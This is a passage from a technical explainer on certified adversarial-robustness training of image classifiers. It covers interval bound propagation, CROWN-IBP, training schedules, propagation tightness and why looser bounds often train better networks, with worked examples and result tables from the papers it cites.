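is at least as large as the loss at every input in the box. This is the certified loss, an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses the margins at an input that an attack has found, which gives a lower bound on the same quantity, and pushing down a lower bound does not guarantee that the worst case improves.

In the worked example, which has one rival, the loss is 0.08 at the centre of the box and 0.47 at the worst input, where the margin is 0.5. IBP's bound of −1.5 gives a certified loss of 1.70, and the triangle bound of −0.5 gives 0.97. A certified loss below ln 2, about 0.69, proves robustness, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1, so every bound must be positive.

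When there are several rival classes, the certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if the bound on each margin is exact. The margin over one rival may be lowest at a different input from the margin over another, but the formula combines the lowest margins as if they all occurred at the same input.

Ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient of an IBP bound with respect to each weight, because IBP consists of multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that training with IBP amounts to training a slightly larger ReLU network.

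Zhang and colleagues credit Wong and Kolter with the inequality behind this loss. Wong and Kolter's paper, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), constructs a convex set that contains every final-layer output the adversary can produce. Its bound is equivalent to Fast-Lin's and encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines. At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues trained small two-layer networks with a semidefinite bound. Both papers appeared at conferences in 2018. According to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Mirman and colleagues became the first to train a certifiably robust network with interval bounds that year.

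Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues made interval training work much better. They replaced Mirman and colleagues' loss with cross-entropy, merged the last layer into the margin before bounding it, and introduced a training schedule. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the first two changes together raised a small network's median certified accuracy from 69.9% to 75.1%. Their largest network gained only 2 points, perhaps because a network with more capacity can compensate for a cruder bound.

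IBP training was also fast. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with normal training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven attack steps. Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per epoch, even with random projections to speed it up.

### What the loss does to one weight

Giving x₂ an adjustable weight w in the worked example shows what gradient descent does with a loose bound:

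m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂).

The original network has w = 1. For any w from 0 to 1, the true minimum over the box is 0.5, which occurs at x₁ = 1, where both ReLUs pass their inputs through and the x₂ terms cancel. IBP gives each neuron an upper limit of 1 + w and subtracts both limits, so its bound is 2.5 − 2(1 + w) = 0.5 − 2w. The triangle lines give a bound of 0.5 − w.

| w | True minimum | Triangle bound | IBP bound | Certified loss with IBP |
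|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The certified loss falls as w shrinks, so gradient descent reduces w. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, six steps bring w down to 0.19, where the IBP bound is 0.11 and the label is certified. IBP could not verify the network before training and now can, although the network was already robust on this box and its worst-case margin has not changed. The true worst-case loss does not depend on w, so minimising it exactly would not have changed w.

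Lowering w can cause errors elsewhere. With w = 1, the margin at the point (0, 3) is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the network assigns the point to the rival class. With w = 0.19, the margin is about 1.9, so the network assigns it to the other class. If the rival label was right, IBP training has introduced a classification error in exchange for a proof about a box around the origin. The network can still respond to x₂, but with x₁ at 0 and w below 0.25, the label changes only if |x₂| exceeds 10.

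The triangle bound is tighter and turns positive as soon as w drops below 0.5, so it would certify the same box while the network retained up to twice as much of its sensitivity to x₂.

### A training run

Minimising the certified loss from the first step rarely works. In Gowal and colleagues' MNIST experiments at ε = 0.4, every network trained at the full radius from the start failed. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as a network that labels every test image a "one".

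A network that ignores its input and gives ten classes equal scores has a certified loss of ln 10, about 2.3, because all its margins are zero. The IBP loss of an untrained deep network can be orders of magnitude higher. The quickest way to reduce it is to make the outputs depend less on the input, and training collapses to a constant network if the optimiser goes too far in this direction.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this by making the problem harder gradually. Their loss is a mixture,

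κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss at radius ε),

in which both κ and ε change during training. On CIFAR-10, a run has 100,000 steps:

- For the first 5,000 steps, the warm-up, the network trains on the ordinary loss alone.
- Over the next 50,000 steps, the ramp-up, ε grows linearly from 0 to its target, and κ falls from 1 to either 0.5 or 0.
- For the remaining 45,000 steps, both stay fixed.

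The target training radius is 10% larger than the radius at which the network must be robust, because a larger training radius improved results on test images.

The worked example shows the effect of a small starting radius. For a general ε, the IBP bound is 2.5 − 2(1 + w)ε. At w = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2.1, and the slope of the certified loss with respect to w is 0.02. At ε = 1, the slope is 1.64, about 75 times as steep. Early in the ramp-up, the certified loss therefore has little effect on the weights, so the ordinary loss can train the network to classify well before the certified loss tightens its bounds.

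The next table shows Gowal and colleagues' best networks. The exact solver had the ten-minute limit described earlier.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | Certified, exact solver | Certified, IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% | 97.08% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% | 91.79% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.34% | 89.66% | 85.12% | 84.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% | 44.12% |
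| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% | 31.56% |

In four of the five rows, IBP, the bound that takes the least compute, certifies almost every image that the exact solver can. It falls about 6 points short on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where training at the small radius does less to tighten the bound. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the network in the last row also had an adversarial term in its loss. Without that term, IBP certified only 26.48%.

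Training on a bound greatly reduces ordinary accuracy on datasets harder than digits. On CIFAR-10, normal training reached 83.34%, while the network in the last row reached 49.49%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, normal training reached 51.16%, while a network trained with IBP at ε = 1/255 classified 15.96% correctly and was certified robust on 6.13%. Gowal and colleagues presented the IBP network as the first provably robust model for that dataset.

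Training a network with IBP makes IBP's bounds tight but can leave other bounds loose. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3. IBP certified 89.32% of test images, CROWN 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's bound 2.23%. At ε = 0.1, all three figures were between 91% and 94%. Sloping lines can be looser than a rectangle, as the worked example showed, and IBP training does not penalize weights that make them looser still. Someone verifying an IBP-trained network should therefore run IBP as well as the supposedly better method.

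### Shorter schedules

Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reduces this to 160 by addressing the causes of instability early in training.

One cause is that the intervals grow from layer to layer. At initialisation, a layer with n inputs multiplies the average interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. The factor of ½ is there because ReLUs halve the interval width on average. If the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, this multiplier is exactly 1, so the average width stays the same from layer to layer. In wide layers, these weights are much smaller than those of the Xavier scheme.

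IBP training also switches off too many neurons. An inactive ReLU outputs the interval [0, 0], which is as tight as possible, so training on the certified loss pushes neurons towards inactivity. A neuron that is inactive on every input contributes nothing and receives no gradient. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that recentres and rescales a neuron's inputs over each batch, counteracts the push towards inactivity by moving the centres of the intervals back towards zero. Earlier certified networks left it out of some or all layers.

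Two extra penalties apply during the ramp-up. The first penalises a layer whose average interval width exceeds the width at the input by more than a set factor. The second penalises an imbalance between active and inactive neurons, measured by how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of the layer's values. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target.

The paper tests which parts matter using a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with five runs per row and IBP as the verifier.

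| Version, 160 epochs | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP training | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| … and the new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| … and the penalties, but not the new initialisation | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All three | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation makes the largest difference, at 2.4 points of certified accuracy. The new initialisation adds 0.8 points when combined with the penalties, but does not help on its own. According to the paper, this is because small weights also reduce the variation in the outputs, which hinders early training, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary classification.

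The full version used only IBP bounds and took 2.6 hours on one GPU. It did better than an earlier 2,000-epoch method, which used tighter bounds during the ramp-up, needed about 22 times as much GPU time, and certified 33.38% on a slightly different network.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues addressed the instability early in training by using a tighter bound during that phase, when it matters most. Full CROWN is far too slow for training. CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from IBP, so it needs only one backward pass, from the margins, and its computation grows with the number of classes instead of the number of neurons. This is practical for ten classes, but training with hundreds needs a later refinement called loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding one margin per class.

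The training loss uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds,

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the loss is still certified. In the worked example, the averaged bound equals 0.5 − (2 − β)w, which is positive for w below 0.5 at β = 1 and for w below 0.25 at β = 0. Zhang and colleagues usually start at β = 1 and lower it to 0 while ε grows, so training begins with the tighter bound and ends with pure IBP. They switch to IBP because training on linear relaxations gave worse networks at large radii.

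On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 33.06% of images, while IBP training on the same architecture certified at most 29.19%. CROWN-IBP was also more reliable across 35 smaller architectures. IBP training failed to converge on some of them when the schedule was short and the training loss didn't include the ordinary loss.

At ε = 2/255, they kept β at 1 until the end and reported 53.97% certified accuracy, compared with 44.12% for Gowal and colleagues' network. This comparison favors the new method, because it uses the CROWN-IBP bound for the new network and the IBP bound for the older one. The exact solver had already certified 50.02% for the older network, which reduces the lead from 10 points to about 4. An exact solver might also raise the CROWN-IBP figure, so 4 points is a rough estimate.

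CROWN-IBP's advantage over plain IBP at large radii may also depend on the training schedule. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 160 epochs and batch normalisation in every layer. Plain IBP certified 32.99% and CROWN-IBP 30.33%. This CROWN-IBP used loss fusion, which the paper found to need longer training, so the result does not rule out a benefit from the original, slower version.

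Both methods let the user choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, a CROWN-IBP network with no ordinary loss in the mixture had 45.98% ordinary and 33.06% certified accuracy. Lowering κ from 1 to only 0.5 gave 54.53% and 30.45%, which is 8.6 points more ordinary accuracy and 2.6 points less certified accuracy. The second network would be better for many applications, but it would rank lower in a table sorted by certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues object to such rankings for this reason and propose comparing the whole range of trade-offs that each method can reach. When they tuned the schedules and weights automatically, most methods produced better trade-offs than their published results.

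### Propagation tightness

The weight w in the example shrinks because x₂ reaches the output along two paths of opposite sign, which IBP cannot cancel. Mao and colleagues generalize this observation to explain what IBP training does to a network. They define propagation tightness as the ratio of the true output radius to the IBP radius.

Both ReLUs of the example stay active throughout a box of radius 1 around an input such as (3, 0). The margin there is 2.5 − 2x₁, so its range has a true radius of 2, while IBP computes 2(1 + w). The tightness is therefore 1/(1 + w), which rises from 0.5 at w = 1 to 0.8 at w = 0.25 and reaches 1 only when w is 0.

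The new initialisation controls interval width, which is different from tightness. Halving all the weights of a layer halves both the true box and the IBP box, so their ratio stays the same. The initialisation therefore cannot make IBP tighter, but it can bring the certified loss down to a scale at which gradient descent works.

Mao and colleagues derive the condition for a tightness of 1 in a two-layer network without ReLUs. Each path from an input to an output runs through one hidden neuron, and the condition concerns the product of the path's two weights. IBP is exact if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have products of opposite sign. In the example, both paths from x₁ to the margin have the product −1, which satisfies the condition. The two paths from x₂ have the products −w and +w, which violate it unless w is 0.

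Networks with no negative weights satisfy the condition automatically, but they are poor classifiers. Allowing negative weights adds little flexibility. If all weights are nonzero and the network has d inputs and d outputs, the signs of one row and one column of the combined weight matrix determine all the others. For d = 10, this leaves 19 free signs out of 100. Unlike an ordinary linear map, a network that IBP bounds exactly therefore cannot have each input raise or lower each output independently.

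Random weights are far from meeting this condition. With d hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, the ratio of expected radii is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Each further pair of layers multiplies the limit by another such factor, so a six-layer linear network whose hidden layers all have at least 500 neurons starts training with a ratio below 0.0002. With ReLUs, the starting ratio for a wide two-layer network is about √2 times higher.

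Mao and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that a small gradient step in IBP training never lowers the tightness if it reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation. The proof assumes that the network is linear, that its tightness is the same for every input and output, and that the true radii respond much less to the weights than the IBP radii do. The example is an extreme case of the last assumption, since w changes the IBP radius but not the true radius. Experiments are needed to test whether trained ReLU networks behave the same way.

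### Tightness in trained networks

Computing the true output box of a ReLU network is as hard as verifying it, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for a vanishingly small box around each input, where no ReLU changes state and the network is linear. On a small MNIST network, the average error of this estimate against exact values was below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

The next table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They certified the IBP-trained networks with a complete verifier but did not report certified accuracy for the adversarially trained ones.

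| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means that the IBP box is about 1,000 times as wide as the true one, which is why interval bounds give no useful information about adversarially trained networks. After IBP training at ε = 2/255, the IBP box is only about 1.25 times as wide as the true one, but ordinary accuracy is 18 points lower. At 8/255, the bound is almost exact, but ordinary accuracy is 27 points lower.

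The two kinds of training differ in more than tightness, so the table alone does not prove that tightness causes the lost accuracy. A second experiment, in which Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network at many radii between 0.00001 and 0.05, makes the connection more convincing. With IBP, tightness rose steadily with the radius to 0.98, while ordinary accuracy fell steeply. With adversarial training, tightness hardly changed. At radii up to 0.005, training for tightness also lowered certified accuracy, and a complete verifier did not need the tighter bound. From 0.01 upwards, it raised certified accuracy.

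A network can be certified without nearly exact interval bounds. In the same comparison at ε = 2/255, a network trained with SABR, which applies IBP to only part of the input box, was certified on 57.7% of images, although its tightness was only 0.182.

### Width and depth

The sign condition suggests that a network trained with IBP needs spare capacity, because the bound rules out so many combinations of weights. Width and depth both add capacity, but at initialisation extra width lowers tightness slowly, while each extra layer multiplies the loss of tightness, which training must then undo.

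Another disadvantage of narrow layers is that they can enlarge the box around a data point. Suppose a linear network compresses its input to k numbers and then reconstructs it. If the data vary in only k directions, the network can reconstruct each data point perfectly, but a box around the point extends in every direction of the original space. For a very high-dimensional input and k = 100, with the directions chosen at random, the smallest box around the reconstructed set has about 8 times the original radius, and the IBP box has about 64 times. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this by copying the input.

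Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and measured how well each fit the data by its IBP-certified accuracy on the training set. This accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should fit at least as well as a shallower one. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, so the deepest networks were under the strongest pressure to have tight bounds. When the researchers instead widened a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width, training accuracy rose throughout, with diminishing returns.

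The benefit of width for IBP training is small on test images. Mao and colleagues' table contains an exception to their claim that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting.

| Dataset and ε | Width | Certified accuracy, standard width | Certified accuracy, wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.10% | 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 93.26% | 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 55.85% | 56.18% |
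| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 19.46% | 19.92% |

Each of these changes is less than half a percentage point on a test set of 10,000 images, so any one could be due to chance. The Tiny ImageNet figures are somewhat more persuasive, because a network of half the standard width certified only 18.76%, and accuracy rose with each doubling. The width of the usual seven-layer network is therefore unlikely to be the main reason IBP training loses so much accuracy.

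## Why do looser bounds often train better networks?

IBP training rules out many useful combinations of weights because IBP cannot bound them tightly. A tighter training bound should rule out fewer, as the triangle bound did for the weight w in the worked example. But networks trained with tighter bounds often end up with lower certified accuracy, which Jovanović and colleagues call the paradox of certified training. At least part of the explanation is that tighter bounds are harder for gradient descent to optimise. The result also depends on the network and the perturbation radius, and at small radii the tighter bound often gives higher certified accuracy.

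### The paradox on MNIST

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five different bounds, then certified each network with the bound used to train it. The table gives their results at ε = 0.3. Tightness is the area described earlier, under the curve of certified share against radius for one normally trained network. Dividing this area by 100 gives the average certified radius on that network, with misclassified images counted as zero and radii capped at 0.07. This average is 0.0073 for IBP and 0.0336 for CROWN.

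| Training bound | Tightness | Certified | Under PGD | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 89.7% | 95.9% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 84.5% | 93.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 84.3% | 92.6% |

CROWN-IBP here means training on the CROWN-IBP bound until the end. With Zhang and colleagues' gradual switch to plain IBP, the method certified 86.6%.

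IBP, the loosest bound, gave the highest certified accuracy, about 17 points above CROWN and DeepZ. Random variation is too small to explain this gap. The IBP figure is the best of ten runs, but the mean was 86.1% and the worst was 85.0%. The other methods had one run each.

Part of the gap could still come from the verifiers, since each network was checked with a different one. But the attack results show that two of the networks are certainly less robust than the IBP network. The CROWN network withstood PGD on only 84.3% of images, while IBP certified 86.8% on its own network. The CROWN-IBP network also withstood PGD on less than 86.8%. The DeepZ and symbolic-interval networks withstood PGD on 87.0% and 87.9%, so they could be as robust as the IBP network and just harder to certify.

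At smaller radii, the paradox weakens or reverses. The next table gives certified accuracy for the convolutional network and for a fully connected one.

| Network and ε | IBP | Symbolic intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 0.1 | 89.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Fully connected, 0.2 | 82.4% | 76.6% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Fully connected, 0.3 | 74.0% | 57.0% | 70.5% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
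| Convolutional, 0.1 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 91.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |

On the fully connected network at ε = 0.1, three of the four tighter bounds beat IBP, and DeepZ still beats it at 0.2. At 0.3, IBP leads with 74.0%, but this is again the best of ten runs. The mean of those runs, 70.7%, is almost the same as the single CROWN-IBP result. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP certified 29.0%, compared with 24.3% for the best tighter bound. Jovanović and colleagues therefore claim only that no tighter bound beats IBP consistently.

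The word "tighter" also needs care. The tightness figures come from a normally trained network at radii up to 0.07, and IBP training can reverse the order, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On the IBP-trained convolutional network here, at ε = 0.3, IBP certifies 86.8% of images, CROWN 46.7% and DeepZ 12.4%. (The appendix with these results appears to have the CROWN and DeepZ headings swapped, since its figures match the main results only if they are exchanged.)

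### What a perfect optimiser would find

Suppose that, for any weights, a tighter bound certifies every input that a looser bound does. At the weights where the looser bound certifies the most inputs, the tighter bound certifies at least as many, and it may certify more at other weights. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter bound could never give lower certified accuracy.

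Symbolic intervals and IBP are such a pair. Symbolic intervals certify 83.7% of images on the network trained with them, and 86.8% on the network trained with IBP. Better weights for symbolic intervals therefore existed, but the optimiser did not find them when training with symbolic intervals.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for CROWN, because CROWN is not strictly tighter than IBP. Still, CROWN certifies 74.0% of images on the DeepZ-trained network, 3.8 points more than on the CROWN-trained one, so here too the optimiser missed better weights. Poor generalisation might also contribute, because these percentages are for test images, and a lower loss on the training images does not guarantee a better test result.

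### Jumps in the loss

Some bounds are hard to optimise partly because they are discontinuous in the weights. CROWN switches its lower line from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ z once more than half of a neuron's input interval is positive, so a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump.

Jovanović and colleagues show this using a network with one input x in [−1, 1], one adjustable parameter w and output 1 + ReLU(x + w). The table gives lower bounds on the output. The DeepZ values come from its lower line, which gives a bound of (1 + w²)/2 for w between −1 and 1.

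| w | True minimum | IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true minimum stays at 1, and IBP's bound always equals it. CROWN's bound falls from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero. Its slope just to the left of zero is 0, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the drop. If another part of the loss pushes w upwards, gradient descent moves w past zero and CROWN's bound drops.

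Symbolic intervals jump when a neuron becomes active, because they switch from a constant bound to an exact linear expression. For example, suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0, and computes each term with a separate neuron. For w between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable and the lower bound is −(1 + w). This bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to the exact value, 0. Just below w = 1, a gradient step that raises the bound lowers w, moving it away from the jump and towards w = −1. The bound is also 0 there, but only because both neurons are off.

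The IBP and DeepZ relaxations change continuously with a neuron's input bounds l and u. The slope of DeepZ's lines, λ = u/(u − l), tends to 1 as the neuron becomes active and to 0 as it becomes inactive, so the relaxation approaches the exact function continuously in both cases.

In larger networks, any unstable ReLU can cause such jumps. Jovanović and colleagues found jumps in the CROWN, CROWN-IBP and symbolic interval bounds along the gradient direction in a normally trained five-layer MNIST network, and CROWN had the most. Networks trained with CROWN or symbolic intervals had far fewer jumps in those bounds but still performed poorly. The researchers suggest that the jumps had hindered training at an earlier stage, which fits the results but would be hard to prove from the finished networks.

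### Sensitivity

Jumps can't explain DeepZ's poor results at large radii, because its bound has none. In the minimal network, however, the bound has a valley at w = 0, although the true minimum is flat. Raising the bound from w = −0.1 moves w towards −1 and makes the neuron inactive, whereas starting from 0.1 moves w towards 1 and keeps the neuron active. A small difference in the starting weights therefore determines where training ends.

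Jovanović and colleagues measure how complicated the loss can become by shifting the first layer's weights by δ in the gradient direction and writing each bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. A bound's sensitivity is the highest degree that can appear. For IBP and symbolic intervals, the sensitivity is 1 because every step is linear or a ReLU, so the bound is piecewise linear in δ.

For DeepZ and CROWN, the slope λ is a ratio of bounds that depend on δ. Multiplying by it raises the degree to 2 after the first ReLU layer. The next affine layer adds M such ratios, where M is the number of neurons per layer, and putting them over a common denominator can raise the degree to 2M. Each further ReLU layer can triple the degree, and each further affine layer can multiply it by M. A network with two hidden layers can therefore have a sensitivity of up to 6M², or 60,000 for 100 neurons per layer.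 CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from IBP, which lowers this limit to 20,100.

These numbers are worst-case limits on the degree, so they show only that the loss can be complicated. A high-degree polynomial may still be almost flat if its coefficients are small. The researchers plotted cases in which gradient descent got stuck at a poor solution with CROWN and DeepZ but reached a better one with IBP. But they chose the random networks that best illustrated the effect, so the plots don't show how often it happens.

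IBP is the only one of the five bounds that is both continuous and insensitive, and it usually performs best. This is limited evidence that the two properties explain its advantage, since any other property unique to IBP would fit equally well. The properties also don't predict how the other four bounds rank. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet at ε = 0.3 it beats DeepZ, which has only one of these defects, on both MNIST networks.

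### Repairing one property at a time

Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the bounds by combining different upper and lower lines. None of the modified bounds trained a better network than IBP did, and many of the changes meant to repair one property made another worse.

One modification makes CROWN always use h ≥ z for unstable neurons, so that it no longer switches lines. In the minimal network, this removes the jump at w = 0 but creates a larger one at w = −1, where the neuron becomes inactive and the bound changes from −1 to 1. A second modification also uses h ≥ z for inactive neurons, which removes that jump. The bound is then w, which is continuous but very loose. At w = −5, it is −5, although the output is always 1. Training with either modification produced worse networks than training with ordinary CROWN.

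A more controlled experiment starts from IBP and makes it looser. The continuous version widens every neuron's input interval by ω at both ends before the ReLU. The discontinuous version widens each end by an amount between 0 and ω, so for the same ω it is always at least as tight. This amount repeatedly grows and drops back as the interval moves, and a second parameter, F, sets how often it drops. The table gives average certified accuracy over four runs on the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3.

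| ω | Continuous | Rare jumps (F = 1) | Frequent jumps (F = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 11.3% |

In the continuous column, networks get steadily worse as the bounds they are trained with get looser, so tightness does help when continuity stays the same. Rare jumps do less harm than the extra looseness of the continuous version. Frequent jumps severely harm training once ω reaches 1, and from ω = 2 every run collapsed to a trivial network.

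This experiment is the best evidence that discontinuity can harm training, but the sawtooth also makes each endpoint 1 + ωF times as steep between its drops. At ω = 1 and F = 1,000, each ReLU layer can therefore enlarge the gradient about a thousandfold, which could explain some of the damage.

### Rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues suspected that tight relaxations over-regularise the network, meaning that they restrict its weights more than robustness requires. The results at ε = 0.3 fit this idea, because ordinary accuracy was also about three points lower with DeepZ and CROWN than with IBP. The fully connected networks at ε = 0.1 are evidence against it, because their ordinary accuracy was 98.6% with CROWN and 98.3% with DeepZ, but 94.8% with IBP. If over-regularisation is the cause, it must appear as the radius grows.

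DeepZ's lower line allows negative outputs, which IBP rules out. This error grows with the neuron's input interval, and the relaxations of later layers compound it. Training with DeepZ at a large radius may therefore have to suppress unstable neurons more strongly than IBP training does. No experiment described here isolates this effect.

Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the smoothness of the loss determines how well a bound trains. Smoothness here means how much the loss varies along the optimiser's path, as Balauca, Müller and colleagues explain in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues' theory assumes a Lipschitz continuous loss, whose changes are at most proportional to the changes in the weights. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and symbolic intervals violate that assumption because they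 are discontinuous in the weights. The theory could still apply to DeepZ, and its idea is close to sensitivity, since in both explanations an irregular loss produces misleading gradients.

### Smoothing the loss

If irregularities in the loss cause the paradox, removing them should allow tighter bounds to train better networks. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that this average is continuous and has derivatives of every order if the original loss does not grow too fast, and they argue that averaging also makes local minima shallower. If σ is too small, the irregularities remain, and if it is too large, the loss becomes too flat to guide training.

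In the minimal network, averaging makes the gradient reflect the nearby drop at w = 0. At w = −0.1, CROWN's bound has a slope of 0, but the bound averaged with σ = 0.1 has a slope of about −2.3. Raising the averaged bound therefore moves w away from the drop.

Computing the average exactly is impossible for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. The first, policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), compares the loss after adding random noise to all the weights with the loss after subtracting the same noise from the original weights. Repeating this for 128 pairs estimates the slope without backpropagation. PGPE therefore works even for bounds without a usable gradient, but it explores only 128 directions at a time in a space with thousands of dimensions.

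The first experiment used a 5,200-parameter network on MNIST and a 6,800-parameter network on CIFAR-10. PGPE started from adversarially trained weights to save time. MN-BaB, a complete verifier, certified all the networks, so none had an advantage or disadvantage from being certified with its own training bound.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
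|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP has the best result in every row when training uses ordinary gradients. Switching to PGPE puts CROWN first in every row, as we would expect from the explanation, but this is partly because PGPE makes IBP 3 to 4 points worse. At the smaller radii, CROWN with PGPE beats the best ordinary result by 0.3 and 1.3 points. At the larger radii, its lead among the PGPE results is less than half a point, and it remains about 3 points behind IBP with ordinary gradients.

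PGPE is far too slow for larger networks. Some of these runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. In one MNIST experiment, quadrupling the number of noise samples raised certified accuracy by 0.3 points and increased computation from 304 to 1,192 GPU-hours.

The faster approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed settings of the weights. It takes about twice as long as ordinary training with the same bound and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. Balauca and colleagues used it on CNN5, which has between 166,000 and 1.17 million parameters depending on the dataset, and on a wider version, CNN5-L, with 1.25 million. CNN7, the usual network for IBP-based training, has 13 to 17 million parameters, and training it with CROWN bounds is too slow. The last column below gives the best result for methods that combine IBP bounds with attacks.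 A dash means the comparison has no such result.

| Dataset and ε | Network | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | IBP with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | 96.28% |
| | CNN5-L | – | – | 97.61% | 97.17% |
| | CNN7 | 98.26% | – | – | 98.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| | CNN5-L | – | – | 59.34% | 56.36% |
| | CNN7 | 55.99% | – | – | 63.24% |
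| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN5 | 13.92% | – | 19.73% | 18.07% |
| | CNN7 | 19.82% | – | – | 27.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CNN5 | 87.71% | – | 87.04% | 88.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN5 | 29.12% | – | 25.25% | 29.62% |

At small radii, CROWN with RGS gives the best result on every network it can train. On CIFAR-10, its CNN5-L network certifies 3 points more than an IBP-trained CNN7 with about 14 times as many parameters.

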